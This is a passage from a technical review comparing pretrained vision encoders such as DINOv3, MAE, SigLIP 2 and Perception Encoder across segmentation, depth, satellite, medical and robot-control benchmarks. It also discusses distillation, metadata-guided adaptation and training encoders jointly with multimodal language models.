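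| ObjectNet | Nothing further (uses the ImageNet head) | 79.0 | 78.6 | 80.2 |
| iNaturalist 2021 | Linear head, 41 million | 89.8 | 82.7 | 87.0 |
| ADE20K segmentation | Linear head, 0.6 million | 55.9 | 42.7 | 38.9 |
| Indoor depth error | Linear head | 0.309 | 0.494 | 0.590 |
| Actions in video (Kinetics-400) | Four-layer Transformer, roughly 50 million | 87.8 | 86.9 | 87.9 |
| Tracking objects in video (DAVIS) | Nothing | 83.3 | 62.9 | 49.8 |

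The three encoders perform similarly on ImageNet and on ObjectNet, a harder set of object photographs. Their differences almost disappear on two cleaner versions of the ImageNet test set. The gaps are much larger on tasks that depend on location.

Of these tests, tracking measures the features most directly because it has no trained head. The program starts with the outlines of the objects in the first frame. It labels each patch in a later frame by finding the most similar patches nearby in earlier frames and averaging their labels. This works only if patches on the same part of a moving object have nearly the same embedding from frame to frame.

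The table is a little unfair to Perception Encoder because it leaves out a spatial version, which Meta made by distilling SAM 2, a segmentation model. That version reached 49.3 on ADE20K, which cuts DINOv3's lead from 17 points to 6.6. DINOv3 is also more than three times as large as either version, but size doesn't seem to explain the pattern. Among ViT-Large encoders, DINOv3 scored 54.9 on ADE20K, SigLIP 2 43.6 and the core Perception Encoder 39.7, while all three were within 0.2 points of one another on ObjectNet. The ViT-Large DINOv3 was distilled from the largest one, though, so it benefited from size indirectly.

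### Large heads on DINOv3

DINOv3's two best-known scores, 66.1 on COCO and 63.0 on ADE20K, required much larger heads.

The COCO score is mean average precision, which rewards finding every object and placing its box accurately. Siméoni and colleagues trained the 100-million-parameter detection head on Objects365, a larger detection dataset, and then on COCO. The system scored 66.1 when it processed each image at several sizes and 65.6 when it used one size. The spatial Perception Encoder scored 66.0 and 65.3, respectively, but its developers had fine-tuned the encoder along with the head, about 2 billion parameters in all. The accuracy is practically the same, but DINOv3 has the advantage that its encoder is unchanged and can serve other tasks in the same pass.

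For segmentation, the head had 927 million parameters, three times as many as ViT-Large. Siméoni and colleagues first trained it on about 240,000 images from two other segmentation datasets, then on ADE20K's 20,000. The result matched ONE-PEACE, which has 2.2 billion trained parameters. The linear head had already reached 55.9, so a head about 1,500 times as large, with more data and higher resolution, added 7.1 points. Both systems can fairly be described as "one frozen encoder for everything", but only the one with linear heads can add a task with very little extra computation.

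To estimate depth, Siméoni and colleagues gave DINOv3 an enlarged Dense Prediction Transformer as its head, which combines features from four of the encoder's layers. They trained the head on synthetic images, where the true distances are known exactly, and tested it on five sets of real images. DINOv3's average relative error on indoor scenes was 4.3%, compared with 4.4% for Depth Anything V2, which fine-tunes a DINOv2 encoder. On another set, ETH3D, DINOv3's error was 5.4% and Depth Anything V2's was 13.1%. An older fine-tuned system had a lower error than DINOv3 on one set, 18.2% compared with 25.6%.

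### Training every method on the same videos

DINOv3 and its rivals differ in data, size, training length and loss, so we can't tell from these scores which of those differences matter. In August 2026, Englert and Dubbelman kept more of these factors fixed in the short ViT-Base runs whose ImageNet and camera-rotation results appeared earlier. They trained on Kinetics-700 videos at 224 by 224 pixels, using single frames for image methods and eight-frame clips for video methods.

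The video methods also trained a temporal neck, which relates the frames to one another through attention layers after the encoder. Englert and Dubbelman removed it for tests on still images so that all methods used the same encoder. The table gives results for frozen features with small heads.

| Method | ADE20K | Indoor depth error | Kinetics-700 | Something-Something V2 | Camera translation | Point tracking |
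| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2's method | 25.0 | 0.97 | 59.8 | 49.5 | 11.1 | 66.0 |
| I-JEPA | 14.3 | 1.11 | 55.2 | 48.4 | 10.8 | 66.4 |
| MAE on images | 10.2 | 1.20 | 53.4 | 47.8 | 25.1 | 70.3 |
| MAE on video | 4.4 | 1.21 | 52.8 | 51.3 | 34.8 | 71.4 |
| V-JEPA | 6.8 | 1.23 | 47.5 | 45.4 | 24.5 | 64.9 |
| Diffusion on images | 3.7 | 1.26 | 40.4 | 36.7 | 25.1 | 67.9 |

In diffusion training, a network learns to recover a clean image from a version with random noise added. Kinetics-700 and Something-Something V2 both test action recognition, but Something-Something V2 depends more on motion.

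The best method depended on the task, even when the data and network were the same. DINOv2's method came first and I-JEPA second on all six still-image tests. Video MAE came first on four of the five video tests, though its segmentation was very poor.

Training one network with both of the winning losses gave 62.7% on ImageNet and 81.6% on camera rotation, compared with 45.2% on rotation for DINOv2's method alone. The rotation score was only 53.3% when the head used the encoder's output directly, without the trained neck, so a developer who reused only the image encoder would lose most of the gain on rotation.

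Each run used only 144 to 224 GPU-hours. The released DINOv2 encoder took about 22,000 GPU-hours to train and scored 49.5 on ADE20K in Siméoni and colleagues' tests, nearly twice the 25.0 that its method reached in these runs. The resolution and heads also differed, but the effect of scale looks at least as large as the 15-point gap between DINOv2's method and MAE. The ranking is good guidance for a team with a few hundred GPU-hours, but weaker evidence about the largest encoders.

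### Six encoders for satellite images

Romero, Lv and Karimzadeh (2026), in *How do Self-Supervised Remote Sensing Vision Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, found similar instability among six 12-layer encoders pretrained on satellite data. Three of them, an MAE, MoCo and the original DINO, are also the same size and were trained on the same million samples, so they make the cleanest comparison. The table gives results for these three with the encoders frozen. The first two rows show R², the share of a quantity's variation that a linear head predicts, and the other rows show mean intersection over union from heads trained on a tenth of the labels.

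| Test | MAE | MoCo | DINO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biomass, cloud and urban heat | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Area of crops, farmland and forest | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Outlines of small farms | 23.6 | 37.1 | 34.9 |
| Marine debris and oil spills | 33.9 | 27.4 | 32.3 |
| Floods | 78.8 | 84.3 | 80.7 |

The first two rows have exactly opposite orders. Biomass is closely related to simple combinations of a satellite's colour bands, which training a network to reconstruct pixels is likely to preserve. Telling crops from forest requires more abstract features, and the joint-embedding methods did better at it. TerraMind, which had by far the largest pretraining set-up of the six encoders, was best at mapping floods and worst at outlining farms, where it scored 12.5.

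Even the choice of distance measure in a nearest-neighbour test changed the ranking. With a tenth of the labels of EuroSAT, a land-cover dataset, MoCo was the best of the six by Euclidean distance, at 94.0%, and the worst by cosine similarity, at 74.1%. That difference is surprisingly large given that the embeddings were the same, and the test would be worth repeating.

Romero and colleagues also attached linear heads to intermediate layers. For most encoders, the best features for a given task came before the last layer. Information about land cover built up over the first few layers and then levelled off, while quantities such as biomass were often easiest to predict from early layers. TerraMind, the exception, improved up to the last layer on every task except predicting cloud. For DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues found that depth estimation and tracking worked best with features from around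 layer 32 of 40, but the last layer was nearly as good and is a sensible default.

Choosing the right encoder layer can make up for using a simpler segmentation head. On flood segmentation with a tenth of the labels, a head that used only the sixth layer averaged 84.4 across the six encoders. UPerNet, a standard head that combines several layers and has 6 to 20 times as many parameters, averaged 82.8. With all the labels, UPerNet was slightly ahead. These differences are smaller than the typical spread between encoders. Picking the best layer after seeing the scores also biases the comparison toward the simpler head, but a small head is still worth trying first.

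### Why the ranking changes with the test

The results so far suggest that masked autoencoders gain most from fine-tuning, that caption-trained encoders do better where language matters, and that self-supervised encoders do better on dense tasks. Some of these rules of thumb hold up better than others.

The rule about fine-tuning comes mainly from ImageNet, where a linear head could use only part of what the 2021 MAE had learned. On PASTIS, a test of mapping 18 crop types, the MAE in Romero and colleagues' study gained the most from fine-tuning of the six encoders, 5.3 points with one of the heads. But MoCo gained 5.2, and Prithvi, also a masked autoencoder, gained only 1.5. On the flood task with a tenth of the labels, fine-tuning lowered the MAE's score by 2.9 points and raised DINO's by 4.4. So the rule isn't reliable enough to predict what fine-tuning will do on a new task.

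Whether fine-tuning helps seems to depend more on the task. Averaged over encoders and heads, it added 5.1 points on PASTIS and subtracted 0.2 on flood mapping. Separating 18 crops is much harder than separating water from land, so the encoder has more to gain from training on the labels. Freezing the encoder roughly halved the training time, so it is an easy choice for a task like flood mapping.

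Fine-tuning also hides differences between encoders. Romero and colleagues included a ViT-Base trained on ImageNet's labels, with no satellite images. With the encoders frozen, it scored 23.9 on PASTIS, while the six satellite encoders averaged 37.3. After fine-tuning, it scored 41.0 and they averaged 41.7.

The same happens among masked autoencoders. *Growing to See* (2026) examines pretraining that starts with a shallow network and adds layers as it trains. After 500,000 steps, a ViT-Large trained with one such method, stacking, beat an ordinary MAE on every frozen test. After fine-tuning, the two reached 85.62% and 85.71%, respectively. After 50,000 steps, stacking had the best fine-tuned score, but another growing method scored best when heads were trained on the frozen encoder. Fuller and colleagues found that exchanging class tokens greatly improved MAE's frozen features but raised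 its fine-tuned ImageNet accuracy only from 83.0% to 83.1%. A team that plans to fine-tune on plenty of labels can therefore worry less about which encoder it starts from.

Training on captions gives an encoder a clear advantage when the task involves words. Siméoni and colleagues trained a text encoder to match the ViT-Large version of DINOv3, so that it could compare images with sentences as CLIP does. DINOv3 then found the right caption for a COCO photograph 63.7% of the time, compared with 71.4% for SigLIP 2 and 75.9% for Perception Encoder. But DINOv3 did best at matching category names to regions of an image, scoring 24.7 on ADE20K, compared with 17.6 for Perception Encoder and 10.8 for SigLIP 2. Captions evidently teach an encoder more about what a picture shows than about where things are in it.

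These scores are for particular encoders, and better captions may change them. *TuringViT* (2026), a report from the carmaker XPeng, claims higher average scores than SigLIP 2 on classification and retrieval without task-specific training, using a tenth of the data. Here too the developer tested its own encoder, and it attributes much of the gain to rewriting and filtering the captions.

The *Technical Report for the ICRA 2026 GOOSE 2D Fine-Grained Semantic Segmentation Challenge* (2026) independently supports the rule about dense tasks. It compares ViT-Large-size encoders on outdoor scenes with identical training settings. Encoders with masked-image and self-supervised pretraining scored higher than those with image-text pretraining, and the best and worst encoders were 4.7 points apart. With a stronger recipe, an 840-million-parameter DINOv3 reached 74.7, compared with 66.1 for a 3-billion-parameter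 supervised encoder. The report attributes the 4.7-point gap to "pretraining alone", which is reasonable if pretraining includes the images. But the encoders learned from different image collections, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

However, self-supervision alone doesn't guarantee good results on dense tasks. Web-DINO, a self-supervised encoder with 7 billion parameters, scored 42.7 on ADE20K with a linear head in Siméoni and colleagues' tests, the same as SigLIP 2. DINOv3 scored 13 points more at a similar size. DINOv3's curated images and its repair of the patch tokens probably account for much of that difference, although nobody has separated their effects on Web-DINO. Newer encoders aren't always better on dense tasks either. The original DINO beat the much larger DINOv2 at finding objects without a trained head, 61.1 to 55.6 on one dataset.

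### Text, fine detail and unfamiliar images

Encoders trained without captions are weak at recognising things by the text on them. On German traffic signs, a test on which CLIP did well in 2021, a linear head on DINOv3 reached 87.5%, compared with 94.8% for Perception Encoder, which was trained with captions. On a dataset of products sold online, the scores were 65.2% and 80.7%. Siméoni and colleagues think an encoder finds it much harder to learn what written characters stand for without paired text. Still, DINOv3 reached 86.0% on one set of logos, up from DINOv2's 52.9%, and it beat Perception Encoder by 1.6 points on a set of retail products.

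Fine detail is difficult because each patch token describes a square of 256 pixels, so a linear head that labels tokens can't draw a precise boundary inside one. Siméoni and colleagues give this coarseness as a reason for using such a heavy segmentation head. Larger input images help, but doubling the side from 256 to 512 pixels multiplies a ViT-Large's computation by 4.4.

Some encoders also lose detail in their deeper layers. Romero and colleagues took a patch from a lake and compared its embedding with those of all the other patches in the image. In MoCo's last layer, the lake patch's embedding was similar to nearly all the others, including those from land. TerraMind's last layer clearly separated the lake from the land.

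Siméoni and colleagues tested DINOv3 on photographs grouped by income and region. Accuracy was 90.9% in the highest income group and 69.6% in the lowest, a gap of 21 points that an average over the whole test would not show. By region, accuracy was 90.7% for Europe and 76.7% for Africa. DINOv2 did slightly worse in all of these groups.

Features can transfer well to images unlike the training images when the task is to recognise categories. Siméoni and colleagues compared two 7-billion-parameter versions of DINOv3, one trained on web photographs and the other only on satellite images. Across six satellite classification tasks, the web version averaged 81.6 and the satellite version 81.1, and the web version was also ahead on six segmentation tasks. But the satellite version measured tree height more accurately, with a mean error of 2.02 metres on images of France, compared with 2.17 for the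 web version. Judging height from above depends on the sensor and the angle of the sun, and a model can learn little about these from web photographs.

Unfamiliar data can also make an encoder's features look worse than they are. *Masked and Predictive Self-Supervised Pretraining for Brain MRI* (2026) reports that the standard settings for training a classifier on a JEPA encoder's frozen features didn't suit scans from two outside datasets, one for grading tumours and one for classifying autism. The classifier needed a learning rate ten times lower and up to 800 passes through the data. An evaluator who used the same settings for every dataset would probably have attributed the poor results to the encoder.

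Encoders trained on still images also handle motion less well. On Something-Something V2, DINOv3 scored 70.1% with a four-layer head, while V-JEPA 2, which learned from video, scored 73.8%. In *From Static to Dynamic*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that crops and rotations don't prepare an encoder for real changes, such as those in a horse's shape as it jumps. They added one linear layer with normalisation to frozen image encoders and trained it by matching each patch in one frame to similar patches in another, then matching back. The loss is lower when the return match ends at the starting patch.

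At first, the loss fell quickly even when the two frames came from unrelated videos, because the networks could match patches back to their starting points by position alone. Liu and colleagues prevented this by distorting the position embeddings when matching patches back to the first frame. After five passes through the training videos, the new linear layer improved results on video tasks for all eight encoders they tried. Since a linear layer can only recombine numbers that the encoder already outputs, much of the information needed to follow objects must have been in those outputs.

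### Robot control: does the best encoder stay best?

Vision-language-action (VLA) models take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. Developers usually keep whichever encoder came with the language model they started from. In *Encoder Winners Do Not Reliably Transfer Across VLA Backbone Scale*, Zeng and She (2026) asked whether the encoder that works best in a small VLA model also works best in a larger one.

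They replaced the encoders of SmolVLA (450 million parameters) and π0.5 (3.3 billion). Everything else stayed frozen except a small layer that converts the new encoder's features to the right width. The table shows the mean squared error in predicting the movements in recorded demonstrations, where lower is better, averaged over three runs. One set of tasks varies the positions of objects and the other varies the objects themselves.

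| Model and tasks | SigLIP | DINOv2 (small) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SmolVLA, positions | 0.0706 | 0.0734 |
| SmolVLA, objects | 0.0628 | 0.0675 |
| π0.5, positions | 0.0267 | 0.0256 |
| π0.5, objects | 0.0215 | 0.0217 |

SigLIP had the lowest error in every run on SmolVLA. On π0.5, it lost on the position tasks and practically tied on the object tasks. This reversal is weak evidence, because the gap of 0.0011 is smaller than the usual variation between runs, and the two encoders tied in one of the three runs. But the experiment does show that SigLIP's lead of 4% to 7% on the small model did not predict how it would do on the large one. RepViT, a small convolutional network, was the worst encoder on both models, with 1.7 to 2.2 times the error of the best encoder across all four comparisons.

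The two models differ in much more than size, including their language models and training data, so size may not be the cause. Zeng and She also measured only prediction error on recordings. Neither model could complete the tasks by itself, because both were built for a different robot.

Adapting the encoder mattered more than choosing between these two. In a smaller set of runs, Zeng and She added a few trainable weights to SigLIP, which lowered its error by 22% in SmolVLA and 13% in π0.5. ImageNet accuracy didn't help in choosing an encoder. SigLIP had the lowest ImageNet score of the four they tried, although the published scores came from different kinds of tests.

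### How to read a transfer table

A fair comparison of training methods first requires encoders trained on the same images. Tables of released encoders almost never meet this condition, so they are useful for choosing an encoder but can't show which training method is better.

Changing the image resolution alone can reverse a ranking. Siméoni and colleagues compared a small convolutional network distilled from DINOv3 with the same network trained on labels. On a cleaned version of the ImageNet test, the supervised network scored higher at 256 pixels a side (87.3% to 86.6%) but lower at 512 (83.0% to 87.7%). Comparisons between Transformers should also match the number of patches. An encoder with 14-pixel patches needs a 448-pixel image to get the 1,024 patches that one with 16-pixel patches gets from a 512-pixel image.

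The heads should have the same design and training data, but their learning rates should not be identical, as the brain scans show. A fair test searches the same range of settings for every encoder and reports the best result for each. It also repeats the runs, because many gaps in published tables are under a point.

A fair comparison of encoders requires similar compute in both training and use. At 512 pixels, the largest DINOv3 does 20 times as much computation per image as the ViT-Large version and scores one point higher on ADE20K with a linear head. A table that lists only accuracy makes the larger model look like the obvious choice.

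Test scores can mislead when pretraining included similar images, and this overlap is the hardest thing to check. DINOv3's pretraining data includes ImageNet and also street photographs, which resemble the driving scenes in two of its dense tests. Training on such images without labels is legitimate and may be what a maker of driving software wants, but it makes the scores a poor guide for anyone else. SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder learned from billions of web images, so a similar overlap is hard to rule out. A team can avoid the problem by testing on its own photographs, taken after the encoder's release.

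## Who reuses these encoders, and is separate pretraining still worth it?

Researchers now build on released self-supervised encoders in fields as different as cell biology and robotics. Some keep the encoder frozen, some insert small trainable parts into it, and others start from its weights and train it further.

The best-known systems built on masked autoencoders, Segment Anything (SAM) and RETFound, date from 2023. SAM, Meta's segmentation model, started from an MAE-pretrained Vision Transformer, which its developers trained further on object outlines. RETFound, an encoder for retinal images, started from MAE weights trained on ImageNet, and its developers continued the masked training on about 1.6 million retinal images. In image generation, representation autoencoders keep an encoder such as DINOv2 frozen and train a decoder to turn its patch tokens back into pictures, so the generator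 only has to produce tokens.

Many newer projects start from joint-embedding encoders. *Kepler-Encoder-v0.1* (2026) describes an embedding model for robots that combines camera images with data about the robot's state. It processes the images with a frozen LeJEPA encoder, a ViT-Base trained on ImageNet. *BGG* (2026) finds where a picture was taken by matching it with pictures from a very different viewpoint. It freezes a DINOv3 ViT-Base and adds a small trainable module beside every layer, because DINOv3 alone works poorly when the viewpoint changes this much.

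*EchoDino* (2026) adapts DINOv3 to heart ultrasound in children by continuing its self-supervised training on 3.7 million unlabelled frames. *UltraBench 2* (2026) tests four DINOv3 models on ultrasound, both frozen and fine-tuned. *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection* (2026) compares DINOv3 with the older practice of starting from a model trained on ImageNet's labels. It tests both on segmentation and detection in colour and X-ray images.

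### What a released encoder adds

The fact that a team chose an encoder doesn't show how much it helped. In *Who Needs Labels?*, Gardès, Yi and colleagues (2026) measured this with the same ViT-Large network in four fields: microscopy, wildlife, satellite imagery and X-rays. The microscopy task is to find where in a cell a protein sits. The microscopy and wildlife scores are F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms. The satellite score is accuracy on the group of images where the classifier does worst. The X-ray score is the chance, in percent, that a scan with a given finding ranks above one without it.

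| Training | Microscopy | Wildlife cameras | Satellite images | Chest X-rays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From scratch, on labels | 44.7 | 10.1 | 24.3 | 76.8 |
| DINOv3, fine-tuned on labels | 52.6 | 43.4 | 40.5 | 80.7 |
| DINOv3, frozen | 42.2 | 51.4 | 45.0 | 75.9 |
| DINOv3, more self-supervised training, then frozen | 60.0 | 50.0 | 48.4 | 81.1 |
| The same, guided by metadata | 61.2 | 52.9 | 53.3 | 81.7 |

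Fine-tuning DINOv3 beat training from scratch in every field, by 33 points on wildlife and 4 on X-rays. The frozen encoder did slightly worse than training from scratch on microscopy and X-rays, but beat fine-tuning on wildlife and satellite images. The wildlife and satellite tests use images from conditions the training set doesn't cover, and fine-tuning can make an encoder rely on details that hold only in the training set.

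A hospital with X-rays should therefore expect to train the encoder further, while a team with camera-trap photographs may do better to use it unchanged. More self-supervised training on unlabelled microscopy images added 17.8 points to the encoder's microscopy score when it was then evaluated frozen.

### Reasons for reuse besides good features

An encoder can become widely used because it is convenient, even if another has better features. The most pressing practical reason for separate pretraining is a shortage of labels. Gardès and colleagues repeated the microscopy test with about 940 (1%) of its 94,270 labelled images. A fine-tuned DINOv3 scored 29.3, down from 53.3 with all the labels. The encoder they had first adapted on unlabelled images scored 50.9 with a small head.

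Pretraining is also expensive. Few hospitals or ecology groups could pay for a run like DINOv3's or collect as many images, but downloading the weights costs almost nothing by comparison.

DINOv3 is also easier to reuse because it comes in several ready-made sizes, so a team can choose the model that suits its hardware. Software support reduces the work further. NVIDIA's library, for instance, already pairs the encoder with heads for detection and segmentation.

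Licences can rule out an encoder before anyone tests it. Meta's licence for the original MAE weights forbids commercial use, while its licence for DINOv3 permits it. A release may also lack parts needed for further training. The DINOv3 checkpoint that Gardès and colleagues used had no training heads, so they had to start new ones from random weights. They kept the encoder's layers frozen until the heads had settled, since random heads could have damaged the pretrained features. Laboratory policy prevented them from releasing their adapted weights, so the next microscopy team can use their code but has to repeat the training from DINOv3.

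The features still matter. When Gardès and colleagues adapted a ViT-Large from SigLIP 2, which learned from captions, in the same way, it scored only 21.4 on wildlife, compared with DINOv3's 52.9. They kept the settings they had used for DINOv3, which may exaggerate the gap but probably doesn't explain all 31 points.

### How much use rests on one training run?

Five of the six 2026 projects described so far use DINOv3, and the sixth, the robot model, uses LeJEPA. The six are not a random sample, and *UltraBench 2* also tests other encoders, so this count is not an estimate of market share. Download counts would also measure it poorly, because an automated test can download the same weights thousands of times, while a company can download them once and install them in every product.

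Because the smaller DINOv3 models are all distilled from one network, projects as different as a heart-ultrasound system, a factory inspection system and a program that locates photographs can use encoders derived from the same original network, even when those encoders differ in size and architecture. How much of that network's training they keep depends on how they reuse the encoder. *BGG* leaves every weight of its encoder unchanged, while *EchoDino* trains its encoder further, which changes the weights.

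### Running several encoders, or distilling them into one

Training on captions helps an encoder with language, while DINOv3 is better at locating things, so some developers run several encoders on the same image and combine their outputs. The compute and memory required add up quickly. In *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder*, Zhu, Suri and colleagues (2026) wanted the strengths of three encoders: two versions of Meta's Perception Encoder and a DINOv3 model. Together the three have about 4.4 billion parameters, some 50 times as many as a ViT-Base and far too many for the small devices the researchers were targeting.

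Zhu and colleagues instead distil all three specialist encoders into one. An earlier method, AM-RADIO, trained a student to reproduce the outputs of CLIP, DINOv2 and SAM. Zhu's group found that this works for encoders with more than about 300 million parameters, but that a ViT-Base trained this way falls well short of the specialists. They suspect that a small network lacks the capacity to reconcile several teachers at once, so they first train a large intermediate network, the proxy, and then distil the proxy into the small one.

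The proxy has 1.9 billion parameters. It receives unlabelled images, and for each teacher a small adapter converts its tokens to that teacher's format. The loss for one teacher is

L = L_cos(class token) + 0.9 · L_cos(patch tokens) + 0.1 · L_dist(patch tokens)

L_cos is low when the student's vectors point the same way as the teacher's, and L_dist (a smooth L1 loss) penalises the remaining differences between their values. The program adds up the losses for the three teachers. Before computing these losses, it subtracts the mean from each teacher's outputs and divides by their standard deviation, because otherwise the teacher with the largest outputs would dominate the total.

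The small encoder then learns from the proxy alone, first in a long run at 256 by 256 pixels, then in a shorter one at mixed resolutions. In the second run, the proxy and the small encoder may receive the same picture at different sizes, which prepares the small encoder for tasks at various resolutions. The adapters aren't needed after training.

Zhu and colleagues, who developed the resulting ViT-Base encoder, EUPE, report that it matches or beats specialists of the same size on most tests of recognition, dense prediction and answering questions about images. They trained it on DINOv3's image collection, so its ImageNet scores need the same caution as DINOv3's.

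*A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) provides a partial outside check by connecting many encoders to small language models and ranking the pairs. With one of these language models, a convolutional EUPE encoder averaged 36.7 and a DINOv3 ViT-Large with more than three times the parameters averaged 36.6. But on questions about text in images, EUPE scored 10.9, compared with 11.9 for DINOv3 and 21.1 for a caption-trained ViT-Base. That is a weak result for an encoder meant to combine the strengths of self-supervised and caption-trained encoders, although it covers only one EUPE encoder and one language model.

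Distillation doesn't make the field less dependent on DINOv3 either. A developer who chooses EUPE to avoid DINOv3 would still partly depend on it, because DINOv3 supplied both a teacher and the training images for EUPE's distillation.

### Adapting one encoder with metadata

Gardès and colleagues take the opposite approach and specialise an encoder for one field. Their method, FINO, continues the self-supervised training and adds metadata, the information that scientific images often carry anyway, such as the date, the place or the chemical used to stain a sample. The full loss is

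L = L_DINO + L_iBOT + λ · L_SIGReg + 0.03 · Σₜ Lₜ

The first two terms are the ones DINOv3 uses for whole crops and hidden patches, and L_SIGReg is LeJEPA's penalty against collapse. Each kind of metadata t adds a term of its own. If the metadata consists of categories, such as which antibody stained the cells, the program keeps one prototype p per category, a moving average of the teacher's embeddings for images in it. For an image with embedding z and category m, the term is

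Lₜ = −log [ exp(z·p_m/τ) / Σₙ exp(z·pₙ/τ) ]

This loss has the same form as SimCLR's, but it compares the image with the prototypes instead of with other images in the batch. It is low when the image's embedding is close to the prototype for its own antibody and far from the rest.

Some metadata describe how a picture was taken and have little to do with what is in it. For these, the program reverses the gradient before it reaches the encoder, so the encoder learns to make the category harder to identify. Gardès and colleagues trained encoders to represent the antibody in microscopy, the region in satellite images and the viewing position in X-rays, and to suppress information about the year of satellite images and the time of day of wildlife photographs.

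Adding metadata improved on plain self-supervised adaptation by 4.9 points on satellite images and 2.9 on wildlife, but only 1.2 on microscopy and 0.6 on X-rays. For microscopy and X-rays, most of the improvement over the frozen encoder came from training on the field's own images. For a team with a large unlabelled archive, continuing the self-supervised training is the obvious first step. Including metadata makes each training step only about 3% longer.

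Surprisingly, metadata guided adaptation better than the task's own labels did. On satellite images, metadata gave 53.3, while the labels gave at most 48.5, practically the same as no guidance. Gardès and colleagues also tested each adapted encoder on a second dataset from the same field. The gain over frozen DINOv3 was large for microscopy (58.8 against 46.6 on a measure of how well proteins group by location) but small for satellite images (62.3 against 62.0) and X-rays (88.0 against 87.0).

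The method's training doesn't use task labels, but Gardès and colleagues used labelled validation images to choose which metadata to encourage or suppress, so it isn't entirely label-free. When they instead encouraged every available field, the wildlife score hardly changed, but the satellite score fell to 48.4, no better than without metadata. The 13 satellite fields overlap heavily, and a team without labelled validation images would have had no easy way to notice the drop.

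At low resolution, FINO scored 54.7 on microscopy when training started from DINOv3's weights and 51.4 when it started from random weights. So the released weights still helped after extensive training on microscopy images, but by only about 3 points.

### Training the encoder together with a language model

The strongest evidence against separate pretraining comes from multimodal language models, which take images as well as text. In most of them, a pretrained encoder turns the image into vectors, and the language model processes these alongside the vectors for words. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the encoder needs to be pretrained.

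Published models can't answer this, because they differ in data, size and training. Comparisons also tend to treat the encoder as free, even when its training was enormous. SigLIP 2's 40 billion image-text pairs amount to roughly 10 trillion image tokens. Brown and colleagues therefore compare models by lifetime compute, the total for every training stage:

C_lifetime = Σₛ Cₛ

The budget covers pretraining the encoder, any earlier training of the language model on text alone, and training on images and text together. It excludes a short final stage that teaches every model to answer questions. If pretraining the encoder takes 15% of the budget, 85% is left for the other training it covers.

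Their language models have 1.7 or 4 billion parameters in the main comparisons and up to 6.4 billion in a test of scale. The compute budgets range from 6.5 × 10²⁰ to 2.9 × 10²² floating-point operations, or about 450 to 20,000 GPU-hours at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a realistic rate for a modern data-centre GPU. Everything starts from random weights. Images with captions appear in 30% of the training sequences.

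The study compares four recipes.

| Recipe | Pretrained separately? | Parameters reserved for images | Where they are |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrained encoder | Yes | 0.4 billion | Before the language model |
| From-scratch encoder | No | 0.4 billion | Before the language model |
| In-fusion | No | 0.4 billion | In the language model's first eight layers |
| Encoder-free | No | Almost none | One linear layer for the patches |

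The main score is the average of 16 tests of answering questions about images. These results are for the 1.7-billion-parameter model with a budget of about 10²² operations. Runs that include pretraining use 15% of that budget for it. The ImageNet column shows linear-probe results for each encoder before joint training.

| Encoder | ImageNet | All image questions | Text and charts | Vision-centric questions |
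| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From scratch | – | 49.0 | 43.4 | 51.1 |
| Self-supervised (WebSSL) | 61.5 | 49.3 | 39.8 | 55.5 |
| Writes captions (Cap) | 72.0 | 48.3 | 39.8 | 53.3 |
| Matches captions (MetaCLIP) | 73.0 | 47.5 | 40.3 | 50.2 |
| MetaCLIP, kept frozen | 73.0 | 45.5 | 36.6 | 48.8 |

The encoder trained from scratch practically tied with the best pretrained one. The self-supervised encoder had the highest average despite having the lowest ImageNet accuracy, so ImageNet would again have been a bad guide. It scored 4.4 points higher than the from-scratch encoder on vision-centric questions, such as those about counting and depth, but 3.6 points lower on text and charts. The average hides this trade-off, so a developer who mainly cares about spatial questions might still prefer the self-supervised encoder.

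With the 4-billion-parameter model, the encoder trained from scratch had a clearer lead, scoring 51.2 against 48.1 for the best pretrained encoder. But pretraining used about 27% of the budget at that size, so the pretrained models had much less joint training, and the result is weak evidence about the features themselves.

For someone who can download a pretrained encoder, a comparison that leaves out pretraining compute is more useful. Brown and colleagues gave every model the same joint training and varied only how long MetaCLIP had trained beforehand. More pretraining raised MetaCLIP's ImageNet accuracy from 80.4% to 84.4%, but the score on image questions fell from 43.2 to 41.6, while an encoder trained from scratch scored 43.5. The MetaCLIP encoder did worse than a new one even when they started with a language model already trained on text.

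### Why models still need parameters for vision

Removing the encoder altogether did lower the score, to 39.0 from the 44.4 reached with an encoder trained from scratch, both at a quarter of the budget in the table above. In a related run, a model trained and tested with blank images scored 28, because many of the questions can be answered from their wording. Relative to that baseline, removing the encoder eliminated about a third of the gain from seeing the images. The drop was largest on text and charts, at 13 points.

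The missing parameters alone don't explain the gap. When Brown and colleagues added 0.4 billion parameters, shared by words and images, to the encoder-free language model, its score on image questions stayed at about 39. Across five model sizes, encoder-free models needed about three times as much compute to match those with an encoder.

The parameters don't have to sit in a separate encoder, however. In the in-fusion recipe, a layer that multiplies each token z by a shared matrix W does the following:

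text token: Wz

image token: Wz + ΔWz

The extra matrix ΔW acts only on image tokens. A simpler version, which adds only small image-specific networks after attention, scored 45.0 with them in the first eight layers, about the same as an encoder, but 35.1 with them in the last eight, worse than without them. Image tokens seem to need their own processing in the early layers, while they are still close to raw pixels. The in-fusion design can also answer sooner because the language model doesn't have to wait for a separate encoder to finish.

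An earlier study by Shukor and colleagues found that encoder-free models do as well as those with an encoder. Brown and colleagues think the encoders in that study learned too slowly. When they cut their own encoder's learning rate by a factor of 100, its lead over the encoder-free model shrank from 5.3 points to 0.2. Image resolution also matters. In one comparison, a small network with 44 million parameters that compressed images of 640 by 640 pixels matched a full encoder that received 224 by 224 pixels. The dedicated capacity a model needs may therefore depend on how much detail it receives, so the 0.4 billion parameters in this study aren't a general minimum.

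### What current multimodal models do

The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained the vision encoder of its language model Kimi K3 from scratch. According to the model page for *MoonViT V2*, the encoder has about 0.4 billion parameters and learned jointly with the language model by predicting the next token. An earlier encoder in the same line started from SigLIP. The new encoder is about one seven-thousandth the size of K3, which has a reported 2.8 trillion parameters, so starting from a pretrained encoder would save only a small share of the total cost.

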